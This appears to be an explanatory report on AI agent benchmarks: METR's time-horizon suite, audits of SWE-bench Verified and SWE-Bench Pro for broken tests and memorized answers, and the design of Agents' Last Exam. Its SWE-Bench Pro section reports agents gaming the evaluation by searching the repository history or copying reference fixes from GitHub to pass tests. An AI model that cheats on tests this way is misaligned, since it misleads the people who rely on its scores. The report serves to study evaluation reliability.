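METR's own task suite has also had too few long tasks to keep challenging improving agents. The original version had 170 tasks, only 14 of which would take a human eight hours or more. Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026, has 228 tasks, including 31 of that length. METR added 73 tasks for this version. It also removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because of confusing instructions, faulty scoring or openings for cheating.

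The extra tasks made the estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the old suite gave a horizon of 4.8 hours, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 21 hours. The new one gave 5.3 hours, with an interval from 2.8 to 12. But no task in the new suite is longer than 30 hours, and an agent's horizon grows from 8 hours to 30 in fewer than two doublings.

Agents quickly came close to exhausting the suite, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even version 1.1 as "now nearly saturated". That month METR also published its estimate for Opus 4.6, a model released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the estimate, after a correction in early March, was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that she didn't take the specific number literally.

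The interval is so wide because the 50% point is now close to the end of the suite. With a 12-hour horizon and the shallow slope that METR's figures imply for Opus 4.6 ($\beta$ of about 0.6), the predicted success rate on a 16-hour task is 46%. With a 24-hour horizon, it would be 56%. That 10-point difference is close to the standard error of a score near 50% on 31 tasks, which is about 9 points, so the long tasks alone can barely distinguish a 12-hour agent from a 24-hour one.

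The agent passes most of the shorter tasks whichever figure is right, so those tasks can't show which one is. They do rule out a very low horizon, which is why the interval extends much further above 12 hours than below it. Ruling out a very high horizon takes tasks that the agent mostly fails, and the suite has hardly any. Even for 30-hour tasks, the curve predicts a success rate of 37%.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite, which was then just over three months old.

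METR has struggled both to build the long tasks and to measure how long they take people. It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 and estimated the rest. METR typically uses about four attempts per task, so timing a single 40-hour task would take around 160 hours of expert work. Each time the agents' horizon doubles, timing a task that is hard enough for them takes twice as much expert work.

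### How much depends on the analysis

Because there are so few long tasks, analysis choices that used to make little difference now matter. METR's March note began with an example, a mistaken penalty in the fitting procedure that had made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

The note then tested a range of other choices. The table shows several for Opus 4.6, the model most sensitive to these choices because it was closest to the end of the suite.

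| Analysis | 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- |
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as passed | 9 hours |
| Use one steepness for all agents | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Correct for noise in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Leave out public tasks and correct for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

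The 9-hour figure is the strangest because it comes from counting more successes than the model really had. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. Careless mistakes on a few of these tasks can therefore raise the estimated horizon, because the curve has to become shallower to fit them and then crosses 50% at a longer task length.

The noise correction deals with errors in the task lengths. METR found that 80% of individual human attempts were within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four. METR has likely overestimated the lengths of the tasks that appear longest, which inflates the horizons of the best agents. It approximated the effect by adding more noise to the data, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. It considers the result very uncertain and couldn't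 rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

Opus 4.6's result drops when public tasks are left out, but METR suspects that this mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can move the result. Almost all of the drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning tasks that mostly involve optimizing something, which Opus 4.6 does well in general. Although the drop looks like a sign that Opus 4.6 had seen the answers, Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorization.

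METR responds that reasonable alternatives generally give results within the published intervals, and that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. This is true, but it is a weak defence because the intervals are so wide. Most of the alternatives also give a shorter horizon, so 12 hours was probably somewhat high given the recorded data.

The measured growth rate also depends on the tasks. When METR moved from its original suite to version 1.1, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably cover a slightly different range of difficulty, and so reflect a slightly different trend. Both suites still show rapid exponential growth.

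### The November 2026 update

METR extended the method again on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite includes tasks that would take humans far longer than any in the original, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). It also includes some open-ended tasks that require judgement, which a later section discusses.

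The best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week. Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as an example and reports a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, which falls between version 1.1's estimates of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Progress has also been faster than Cotra expected. In January 2026, her median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave about a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours.

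At this pace, the best agents would complete month-long tasks by mid-2027. Measuring them well would require a suite with many tasks longer than a month, and timing people on a month-long task four times would take about 640 hours.

Faisal reports that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. Random errors in the estimates partly cancel out across many tasks, but consistent errors don't. If the estimators think every task takes twice as long as it really does, every horizon will be twice as long as it should be. The doubling time would be unaffected, because every model's horizon would be wrong by the same factor.

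In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how errors in human times affect METR's results and found much the same pattern. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also ignores failed human attempts when it calculates a task's length. Taking them into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas most of the changes in METR's March note lower them.

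One bias could affect the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test for it without more data from METR. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, they would have finished those tasks faster than the people who did the easier ones would have. The long tasks would then look shorter than they should, and the horizon would be growing faster than METR's chart shows.

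## How much of a score comes from faulty tests or remembered answers?

Benchmark scores are too low when unfair tests reject correct work, and too high when weak tests or remembered answers let agents pass tasks they couldn't have done unaided. The best-documented examples are SWE-bench Verified and its intended successor, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI recommended each benchmark, then withdrew its support after an audit.

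Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) examined whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the problems.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each problem, and a separate team rechecked every flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). Three programmers had already screened each of these problems in 2024, when OpenAI put the benchmark together.

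In 49 of the problems, the tests were too narrow because they require one particular way of writing the fix. One example comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user filed an issue asking for Pylint's diagrams to show the types that programmers declare for their variables. The programmer who added this feature wrote a helper function called get_annotation, and the tests import it by name, although that name doesn't appear in the issue. An agent that gives its function any other name fails because the tests crash before they check any diagrams.

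In another 26 problems, the tests were too wide, meaning that they check for things the issue doesn't ask for. A user of SymPy, the algebra library, reported that a function for finding roots in modular arithmetic missed the root zero. The pull request that fixed this also fixed two other issues, and its tests cover all three. The agent sees only the issue about zero. Models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. (The remaining seven flawed problems had assorted faults.)

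We should expect flaws like these when a benchmark takes its tests from real pull requests, because a maintainer writes a test to confirm that one fix works and has no reason to make it accept every other working fix.

### A ceiling near 84%

The 59.4% figure is not the error rate for the whole benchmark. OpenAI picked problems that o3 struggled with, and an unfair test is one reason to struggle, so flawed problems were bound to be overrepresented. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full 500. An agent that solves every fair problem, and has no inside knowledge to help it with the unfair ones, would score

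$$\frac{500 - 82}{500} = 83.6\%$$

The benchmark's noise ceiling is the score above which gains reflect flaws in the benchmark more than ability. The best score at the time was 80.9%, about 13 problems below that ceiling.

The ceiling is only approximate. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 problems, but few of them can have tests that a good agent is unable to pass, because o3 solved them reliably. Some of the 82 flawed problems can still be solved, because an agent can sometimes guess what an unfair test requires, especially if the surrounding code follows a clear convention.

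Other estimates of the error rate vary widely. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", cites an earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, estimated 23%, counting only tests that are too strict. They gave two language models the issue and tests for each of the 500 problems and asked whether some reasonable, correct fix would fail. They counted a problem as unfair only if both models agreed. On problems that earlier human audits and agent results had sorted into fair and unfair, this method caught 89% of the unfair ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones.

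Aggarwal and Hu then tested the flags by running code. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged requirements, then reran 2,186 patches from the top thirty leaderboard entries. These patches had originally failed only the tests for the new behaviour, and 61% passed the looser versions. Because loosening any test lets more patches through, they also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of patches passed those. The gap is decent evidence that many of the original failures were unfair.

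If every newly passing patch were correct, each of the thirty entries would gain between 33 and 60 problems, or up to 12 percentage points. Aggarwal and Hu treat this as an upper bound, since a loosened test can accept a wrong patch. False passes inflate scores, and they seem to be at least as common as false failures. Yu and colleagues' strengthened tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches. Because the two kinds of error partly offset each other, the total score may be more accurate than the verdicts on individual patches.

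The top thirty agents solved 31% of the flagged problems on average, compared with 88% of the unflagged ones. Some of the passes on flagged problems were probably lucky or well-informed guesses, but an agent can also pass an unfair test because the answer was in the model's training data.

### How OpenAI looked for remembered answers

Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's problems or solutions in a model's training data, is hard to avoid with SWE-bench because its issues and fixes are all on public websites that model developers train on.

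OpenAI first noticed remembered answers when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that looked almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter called edit_only, which the issue doesn't explicitly mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, which apparently came from Django's release notes.

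OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three other models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) on every problem in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the issue, the human fix and the tests, and 15 turns to try different ways of drawing out details. A judge model rated how much new information about the problem each reply contained. Since GPT-5's prompts could have given the answer away, a second judge checked for that in the cases that looked most like remembered answers.

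All three models could reproduce parts of the benchmark. Given a fragment of one issue's title, GPT-5.2 wrote the exact lines that a Django programmer added to the login code, including a missing-password check that the title doesn't mention. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function changed by a fix to the astronomy library Astropy, and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected rule for valid usernames from a problem's ID alone.

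The examples prove that each model saw some of the problems in training. They don't show how many points this added to the models' scores, and OpenAI published no rate.

Having seen the answer should help most on badly specified problems. When the issue is clear and the tests are fair, a capable agent can work out a fix from the code, and memory mostly saves it time. On the Pylint problem, an agent has to guess that the function must be called get_annotation or already know it. OpenAI found evidence that models which had seen the problems did better for this reason.

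Contamination therefore matters more as scores rise. An agent at 50% still has hundreds of fair problems left, so an improvement to 60% can easily come from solving more of them. Above about 84%, an agent can improve only by passing the problems where knowing the answer helps most.

### How much is memory worth?

Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, ten points above the ceiling. Even if the model solved all 418 remaining problems, it must also have passed more than 50 of the 82 that OpenAI judged flawed.

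Anthropic examined memorization in the system card it published with the model. A Claude-based auditor compared every patch with the human fix and estimated the probability that the model had memorized the fix. The auditor looked for signs like distinctive comments or identical code where other approaches were possible, and disregarded similarities that any competent programmer would produce. If any attempt by any model looked memorized, Anthropic removed that problem for all the models.

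On SWE-bench Verified, Mythos Preview led Claude Opus 4.6 by 13.1 points. At its reference setting, Anthropic removed 8% to 15% of problems from each of three SWE-bench versions, and the lead shrank by at most 3.5 points on any version. Mythos Preview also stayed well ahead at every other setting. Anthropic concluded that memorization doesn't explain the improvement.

This is good evidence that Mythos Preview is a much better programmer than Opus 4.6, but weaker evidence that 93.9% is the right score. A model can remember the one name a test requires and write everything else itself, so its patch won't look copied. Also, when Anthropic put the suspicious problems back in, the older models' scores fell while Mythos Preview's stayed level. Anthropic says this is consistent with the model having memorized some of the harder problems.

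Patch similarity is also difficult to interpret without knowing how similar independent solutions would be. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which describes a newer programming benchmark, compares the lines Claude Opus 4.6 added in passing patches with those in the reference solutions and reports an average overlap of 0.51, where 1 means identical. Its builders take this as a sign that the model was not reciting the answers. The same difficulty affects a method proposed in *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), which runs a model on the same task in separate sessions and treats identical answers as a sign of memory, because a task with one obvious fix would also produce identical answers.

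Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, asked whether the fix was likely to have been in a model's training data. They first gave the model the beginnings of code snippets unique to one codebase and checked whether it could supply a rare word that the context didn't give away. Several correct completions suggest that the codebase was in the training data. They then looked at the codebase as it stood just before the model's training cutoff and counted the problem as contaminated if the fix was still there. On three open models whose training data is public, the method ranked a contaminated problem above a clean one about 90% of the time.

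When Wu and colleagues removed the contaminated problems, the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified lost more than a fifth of their score on problems that take one to four hours. (A score of 50% would drop below 40%.) The sample was small, since only 45 of the 500 problems take more than an hour even before filtering. The clean problems could also be harder for reasons unrelated to memory. Every SWE-bench fix dates from 2023 or earlier, so for a recent model the clean problems are mostly ones whose fix somebody later rewrote or removed.

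The trend in these losses is probably more informative than their size. The loss fell from 40% for 2023 entries to 5% for 2025 entries. Newer models have presumably seen the fixes at least as often as older ones, so they seem to depend less on having seen them.

Ofir Press (2026), one of SWE-bench's creators, rejects the contamination argument altogether. Scores on such benchmarks start near 0%, he points out, which they wouldn't if models had simply memorized the public answers. The low starting scores show that exposure alone isn't enough to solve most problems. But models could still partly remember some answers, as GPT-5.2 did with edit_only, and a few dozen such cases are enough to push a score past the ceiling.

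### SWE-Bench Pro and its audit

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers instead report scores on SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had designed to be harder and to resist contamination. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the average fix changes 107 lines across four files. The 731 public tasks come from open-source projects with copyleft licences, which Scale expected to deter developers from training on the code. Another 276 tasks come from startups' private code. Experts rewrote each task's description and added a list of requirements so agents would have less to guess.

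At first the benchmark looked like a success. The best models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored 23.3% and 23.1% on the public tasks. GPT-5 scored only 14.9% on the private ones, possibly because it had been trained on some of the public code or because the startups' code was harder. OpenAI's interrogation method found fewer and milder cases of contamination than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

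Eight months after those first scores, the best score on the public tasks was 80.3%. OpenAI audited the benchmark and published the results in July 2026 as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 tasks and flagged 286 that looked faulty, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task in its codebase and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

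OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and retracted its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher. Aggarwal and Hu's two judges later flagged 35% of the public tasks for strict tests alone, but there was no set of known fair tasks for this benchmark to check the judges' false alarms.

Many of the faults were familiar ones, which OpenAI now called overly strict tests and underspecified prompts. Some task descriptions also contradicted the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the instructions asked for a single space but the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

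The audit also found low-coverage tests, which check too little of the requested work and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers saw this as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. In the agent-assisted review, the figure was 4.1%, or about 30 tasks.

### How a score can pass the ceiling

If 30% of the tasks are broken, the noise ceiling is about 70%, yet the best score was 80.3%. Broken tasks are evidently not all failures. If $f$ is the share of tasks that are broken and $g$ is the share of those that the agent passes anyway, an agent that solves every sound task scores

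$$(1 - f) + fg$$

If 30% of the tasks are broken ($f = 0.3$), an agent that scores 80.3% must have passed at least 34% of them ($g \ge 0.34$).

Low-coverage tests can explain some of this, because they don't stop anyone from passing. The engineers counted 249 broken tasks, but for about 69 of them the main fault was that the tests were too easy. Only the other 180 could make a correct solution fail. Excluding those 180 leaves 551 tasks, a ceiling of about 75%. The best agent passed 587, so at least 36 of its passes must have come from tasks with strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions. By the agent-assisted count, the minimum is 26. The real number is probably higher, since no agent solves every sound task.

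An agent can pass a task like that by making the same arbitrary choice as the original programmer, or by remembering what the programmer did. On SWE-Bench Pro, it could also look up the answer during the test. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve, a data company that makes a competing benchmark, found Claude models doing this. Each task's software container included the project's full version history, which contained the fix. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) collected runs in which agents searched the history or downloaded the repaired code from the internet. In response, it hid the history and blocked GitHub's addresses.

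Looking up answers can raise a score by many points. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one frontier model copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model passed only 237 of those tasks. The 114 lost passes are nearly 16% of the benchmark. That is more than enough to lift a score ten points above the ceiling, though the run behind the 80.3% may have had better safeguards.

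The analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because of this copying, and replaced it with Datacurve's DeepSWE. Datacurve had written DeepSWE's task descriptions from scratch, but *TestJack* (2026), an audit of several coding benchmarks, still classified 29 of the 113 tasks (25.7%) as underspecified. This is a milder criticism than OpenAI's, because a vague description does no harm if the official tests accept every reasonable reading of it.

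### The repaired version

Scale AI published its own answer with the AI company Reflection AI in October 2026. Dan and colleagues used AI agents to look for faults in all 731 tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking what the agents flagged. The team then repaired 391 tasks and removed 89.

| Main defect | Effect | Repaired | Removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | Rejects correct work | 119 | 22 |
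| Instructions contradict the tests | Rejects correct work | 10 | 5 |
| Fault in the grader or the environment | Rejects correct work | 228 | 19 |
| Instructions give away the solution | Makes the task too easy | 18 | 4 |
| Tests check too little | Accepts incomplete work | 1 | 33 |
| Other | Varies | 15 | 6 |

OpenAI's figure of 30% isn't necessarily far too low, even though the 480 affected tasks are 66% of the benchmark. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to the grading files, such as running the relevant tests instead of the project's whole test suite. Many of those tasks may have produced the right verdict most of the time before the repair.

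When a test checked for something the instructions left out, the engineers added it to the instructions without changing the test. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, then had to solve the task from the new text. One task asks for a program that lists the applications on a Mac. The hidden test required "Sample" for an app whose name the program couldn't read, but the old instructions didn't say to remove the ".app" ending, and every agent failed. After the engineers added that detail, all five systems in Dan and colleagues' comparison solved the task.

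With internet access blocked, Claude Opus 5 passed all but four of the 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, a score of 99.4%. Each task had a passing solution from at least one system. The benchmark was therefore saturated at the top at release, although weaker systems scored as low as 87.2%. Scores on a subset of 51 hard tasks range much more widely, from 52.9% to 98.0%, but can't separate the top four systems.

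The jump from 80.3% to 99.4% overstates the effect of the repairs. The models are newer, some tasks that had counted against agents were removed, and tasks are easier when the instructions state exactly what the tests will check. Still, much of what looked like a limit on the models' ability was a fault in the tasks. Dan and colleagues describe 27 tasks with repaired instructions, including 18 that no agent setup had solved before. Each of the frontier systems now solves at least 15 of the 27.

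Even after the repairs, some of the 99.4% may come from training on the answers. Blocking the internet stops an agent from looking up a fix, but Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the public fixes are older than the models they tested.

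## What makes a task both realistic and checkable?

The engineers who repaired SWE-Bench Pro often gave agents more detail, such as the rule about the ".app" ending. This made the task fair but less realistic, because someone who wants a list of the applications on a Mac doesn't usually specify how to trim the names.

Benchmark builders constantly have to trade realism against checkability. They want tasks that resemble real work, so that a high score reflects ability outside the benchmark, but they also want a program to check whether the agent succeeded.

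### Realism

A task is more realistic the more of these features it has:

- People earn money doing it. Deleting Amazon's cookies from a browser, one of OSWorld's tasks, is hardly part of anyone's job.
- The agent works with the software and files that professionals in the field use.
- The agent has to produce a whole deliverable, such as a circuit board layout, and not just carry out one step.
- The instructions read like something a client or manager would write, including the things such people leave out.

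SWE-bench does well on most of this list. But its natural instructions also caused many of its faults, because users wrote the bug reports for maintainers who knew the project and could ask questions.

### Checkability

A grader can only mark work that leaves something to inspect, such as a file or a database entry. The ground truth has to be correct, or the grader will reject good work. The instructions also have to specify the result fully enough that any agent that follows them will pass.

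Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, describe a method for generating customer service tasks like those in τ-bench. They call a task valid if a program can check success and an agent can reach the target end state from what the task says. To test the second condition, they give an agent a scrambled list of the correct actions with some details blanked out, and keep the task if the agent reaches the target. This is good evidence that the target is reachable, but a different outcome might satisfy the customer equally well and still fail the check. The Pylint problem in SWE-bench had the same weakness, since an agent could pass by guessing the function's name, but an equally good solution that used another name would fail.

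Instructions can define what counts as correct and still allow more than one right answer. A grader can accept any number within a range, any item from a list of good answers, or anything that meets a set of constraints.

### Where they conflict

Most professional work involves choices that the instructions leave open. A client who commissions a logo would accept many designs and reject many others, but usually couldn't write down the rule for telling them apart in advance. A benchmark builder could specify the colours, shapes and layout precisely enough for a program to check the result, but the task would then no longer test the decisions a designer is hired to make.

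The conflict is milder when the missing information exists and the agent can ask for it. Keren and colleagues first write each task with unambiguous instructions, then make the simulated customer vaguer and less cooperative, since real requests are often ambiguous and change over time. The customer still wants the same flight, so the correct end state stays the same. This works when the customer knows what they want, so it doesn't help with the logo, where the client finds that out partly by looking at drafts.

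### How Agents' Last Exam chooses its tasks

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a large attempt to make tasks both realistic and checkable. The team built the benchmark with more than 250 industry experts and released it in June 2026. It covers 55 subfields of computer-based work, from brain imaging to mergers, and most of its tasks come from projects the experts had already completed.

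In a talk transcribed as Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), Sun and Han explained the three criteria a task must meet and gave examples of what each one excludes.

| Criterion | Fails | Passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Representativeness | Structural engineers' 2D drawings turned into a 3D model in AutoCAD | The same work in Rhino or SolidWorks, which the team says engineers now use for it |
| Complexity | A job that takes one or two clicks | A complete deliverable that takes an expert meaningful time and several steps |
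| Verifiability | Designing an original role-playing game | Reproducing a particular existing game in a new engine |

The last pair shows how much a task can lose when it becomes checkable. An original game has no correct map, so a grader has nothing to compare the agent's map with. If the agent has to copy an existing game, the grader can compare the two maps and the state of play at matching moments. This is still real work, since a studio might well pay someone to move an old game to a new engine. But the agent no longer has to decide what would be fun to play, which is much of what a game designer does.

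Even after the redesign, the check is not fully exact. In the game-copying task that Sun and colleagues describe, a vision model grades the agent by answering yes-or-no questions about screenshots. The model first looks for an orange circle in the corner of the window, which identifies the required engine. If the circle is missing, the agent scores zero. The model also checks whether the map layout and the player's status match the original.

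Some requirements exist only to help the grader. In one task, the agent listens to an orchestral recording and must produce a printable score, a MIDI file (a digital record of the notes) and a screenshot of the score open in notation software. A musician's client would want the score and perhaps the MIDI file, but an agent that leaves out the screenshot gets zero, however good its transcription is. The screenshot is presumably meant to show that the agent really used the software. This requirement fits poorly with the team's general position in the Snorkel AI talk that only the output matters. On some brain-imaging tasks, for example, agents pass even though they ignore the 3D viewer and work directly on the files from the command line.

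### From an expert's project to a test

The machining task gcode illustrates how a project becomes a task instance. It is based on a planning job in PowerMill, a program manufacturers use to work out how a cutting tool should move to carve a part from a blank piece of material.

The team first finds experts through an advisory committee of senior practitioners. Each expert uploads a past project, typically one that took days or weeks, through a web form. The submission needs a description of the job, the input files, the software, the expected deliverable and a way to evaluate it. AI tools on the site help the expert fill in whatever is missing.

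Reviewers then give a verdict in the style of an academic conference, from "major revision" to "strong accept". Sun and Han's team renamed "reject" to "major revision" to avoid discouraging contributors. A proposal that needs revision goes back to the expert.

Engineers turn an accepted proposal into a working task. They set up a virtual machine with the software installed, a folder of inputs that the agent can read, a folder where it must save its work, and a folder of reference results that it can't see. They also write the grader and test the task. If they find a gap in the logic or a missing file, the system emails the expert.

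For gcode, the grader first checks whether the planned cuts would make the tool collide with anything or gouge the part. If they would, the score is zero. Otherwise, it simulates the cutting and compares the resulting shape with the hidden reference at 10,000 points on the surface:

$$\text{score} = 0.70\,f_{0.3} + 0.30\,f_{2.0}$$

Here $f_{0.3}$ is the fraction of points within 0.3 mm of the reference, and $f_{2.0}$ is the fraction within 2 mm. A part with 80% of its points within 0.3 mm and all of them within 2 mm scores $0.56 + 0.30 = 0.86$. By this formula, a part gets full marks only if every sampled point is within 0.3 mm of the reference.

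Finally, a committee of experts checks whether the reference result is correct, whether the grader is too strict or too lenient, and whether the instructions contain enough information to reach the result. These checks take place before a task enters the benchmark and cover much the same faults that OpenAI's audits found in the SWE-bench family.

Realism and checkability hardly conflict in gcode. There are many good ways to cut a part, and the grader accepts any of them because it tests the finished shape instead of comparing the agent's path with the expert's. A collision or a wrong shape would be a failure for the customer too. The main omission is cutting time, which would matter to a machine shop but doesn't affect the score.

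Another manufacturing task gives up more realism to be checkable. The agent uses Moldex3D, which simulates molten plastic flowing into a mould, and must report figures such as the injection pressure and cycle time to within 1% of a hidden reference. The figures are checkable because a file specifies the process settings. An engineer would often have to choose those settings, which is arguably the more skilled part of the work. The remaining work is still hard enough to expose bad habits. Claude Opus 4.7 set up the simulation correctly, but it estimated some of the figures instead of reading them from the finished results, and scored 0.476 out of 1.

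### Size, rotation and scoring

The benchmark has 960 workflows and 1,490 task instances, because a workflow can have several instances that share a grader. Gcode, for example, has 18, one for each workpiece. Of the 1,490 instances, 150 are public and 1,017 are private. The other 323, over a fifth of the total, were still waiting for quality control in the October 2026 version of the paper.

The team plans to release a new public set of tasks about every six months, moving some private tasks into it and retiring old ones, so that training on one set helps a model little on the next. According to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, the official ranking is to be based on the tasks that stay private.

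Each task gets a graded score from 0 to 1. The benchmark reports the average score and the pass rate, which is the share of tasks with full marks. Many graders, like gcode's, set a basic requirement that the agent must meet before it earns any credit for quality. Code does all the grading in 93.2% of the published workflows, and the rest ask an LLM judge (a language model acting as grader) narrow questions. If an expert proposes simply asking a model whether the result looks right, the team redesigns the task or drops it.

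Agents get at most five hours per task, although the original projects often took people days or weeks. This limit seems to matter little, since only 3.8% of runs reached it.

### Launch scores

Sun and colleagues sorted the public tasks into three tiers. Near-Term has tasks that current agents can partly do, Full-Spectrum has a task from each of the 55 subfields, and Last-Exam has the hardest tasks. The table gives pass rates from the original results, along with the revised figures for the top system.

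| System | Near-Term | Full-Spectrum | Last-Exam | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 42.4% | 20.0% | 8.6% | 26.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex (revised) | 38.1% | 22.7% | 0.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Cursor | 32.2% | 20.0% | 5.7% | 21.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 23.7% | 12.7% | 0.0% | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.3 in OpenClaw | 7.6% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 4.4% |

The fall from 8.6% to zero on the hardest tier is a difference of only three tasks out of 35. The paper's most quoted result, that agents pass less than 1% of this tier on average, is weaker evidence about professional work than it seems, because Sun and colleagues describe the tier, Last-Exam, as the tasks on which most agents score 0%. If they chose the tasks partly by looking at agents' results, a score near zero was guaranteed. The overall figure of about a quarter is a better summary of what the best agent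 could do at launch.

The public set is also harder than the benchmark as a whole, because it contains the entire Last-Exam tier. When Sun and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 on the full pool, it passed a larger share of tasks than on the public set. It did well and badly in much the same fields on both, and the two sets of pass rates had a correlation of 0.89.

The revised scores depended much more on the model than on the scaffold. Twelve models in the same scaffold differed by up to 16.8 points, while GPT-5.5 varied by 4.9 points across five scaffolds and Claude Opus 4.7 by 7.2 across three.

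Sun and colleagues also used language models to classify why Claude Opus 4.7 failed tasks in Claude Code. The most common causes were choosing the wrong strategy (30%) and lacking specialist knowledge (25%). Results in the wrong format or place accounted for 10%. So the specifications that make these tasks checkable do cause some failures, but most seem to come from difficulty with the work itself.

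### The latest leaderboard

By late November 2026, Snorkel AI listed Gemini 4 Carbon first on version 1.1, with a pass rate of 45.9% and an average score of 77.4%. Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 both passed 43.4% of the tasks, and GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6%. The leaderboard doesn't break the scores down by tier, so it doesn't show how much progress agents have made on the hardest work.

The best pass rate nearly doubled in about five months, but some of the increase probably comes from a change of tasks. The first release had 147 public tasks, and version 1.1 has 122. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* lists pass rates of 38.2% for Opus 5.5 and 34.2% for GPT-6 Astra on the archived leaderboard for the first release. Their pass rates were about 5 and 8 points higher on version 1.1, although differences in how the models were run may have contributed.

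The ranking is also less certain than it looks. With 122 tasks, a pass rate of 45.9% has a standard error of about 4.5 points. Even if two agents' results had a correlation of 0.5, their pass rates would need to differ by nearly 9 points for the gap to be significant. Only 7.4 points separate the top eight systems. By the definitions used earlier, the top of this leaderboard has stagnated or is close to it, even though no listed agent passes half the tasks.

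### Does it represent the economy?

Sun and colleagues say their benchmark is the first to cover all 55 industries in the US government's classification of occupations. Other benchmarks cover these industries poorly, which is useful context for judging the claim.

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (March 2026), Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues mapped 43 agent benchmarks onto the 1,016 occupations in O\*NET, a US government database of what workers do. They analysed a sample of 10,288 of the benchmarks' 72,342 tasks. A language model matched each task to the occupations and skills it involved, and two people who checked 90 of the matches agreed with it about 90% of the time.

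The benchmarks concentrate on computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US jobs. Other work that people mostly do on computers hardly appears. Wang and colleagues classified 88% of management tasks as digital, but only 1.4% of the mapped benchmark examples involved management. The figures were 71% and 0.7% for architecture and engineering, and 70% and 0.3% for legal work.

Coverage of skills was just as uneven. Most examples involved getting information or working with computers, which together make up less than 5% of employment when weighted by their importance in each job. Few examples involved dealing with other people, which is part of nearly every job.

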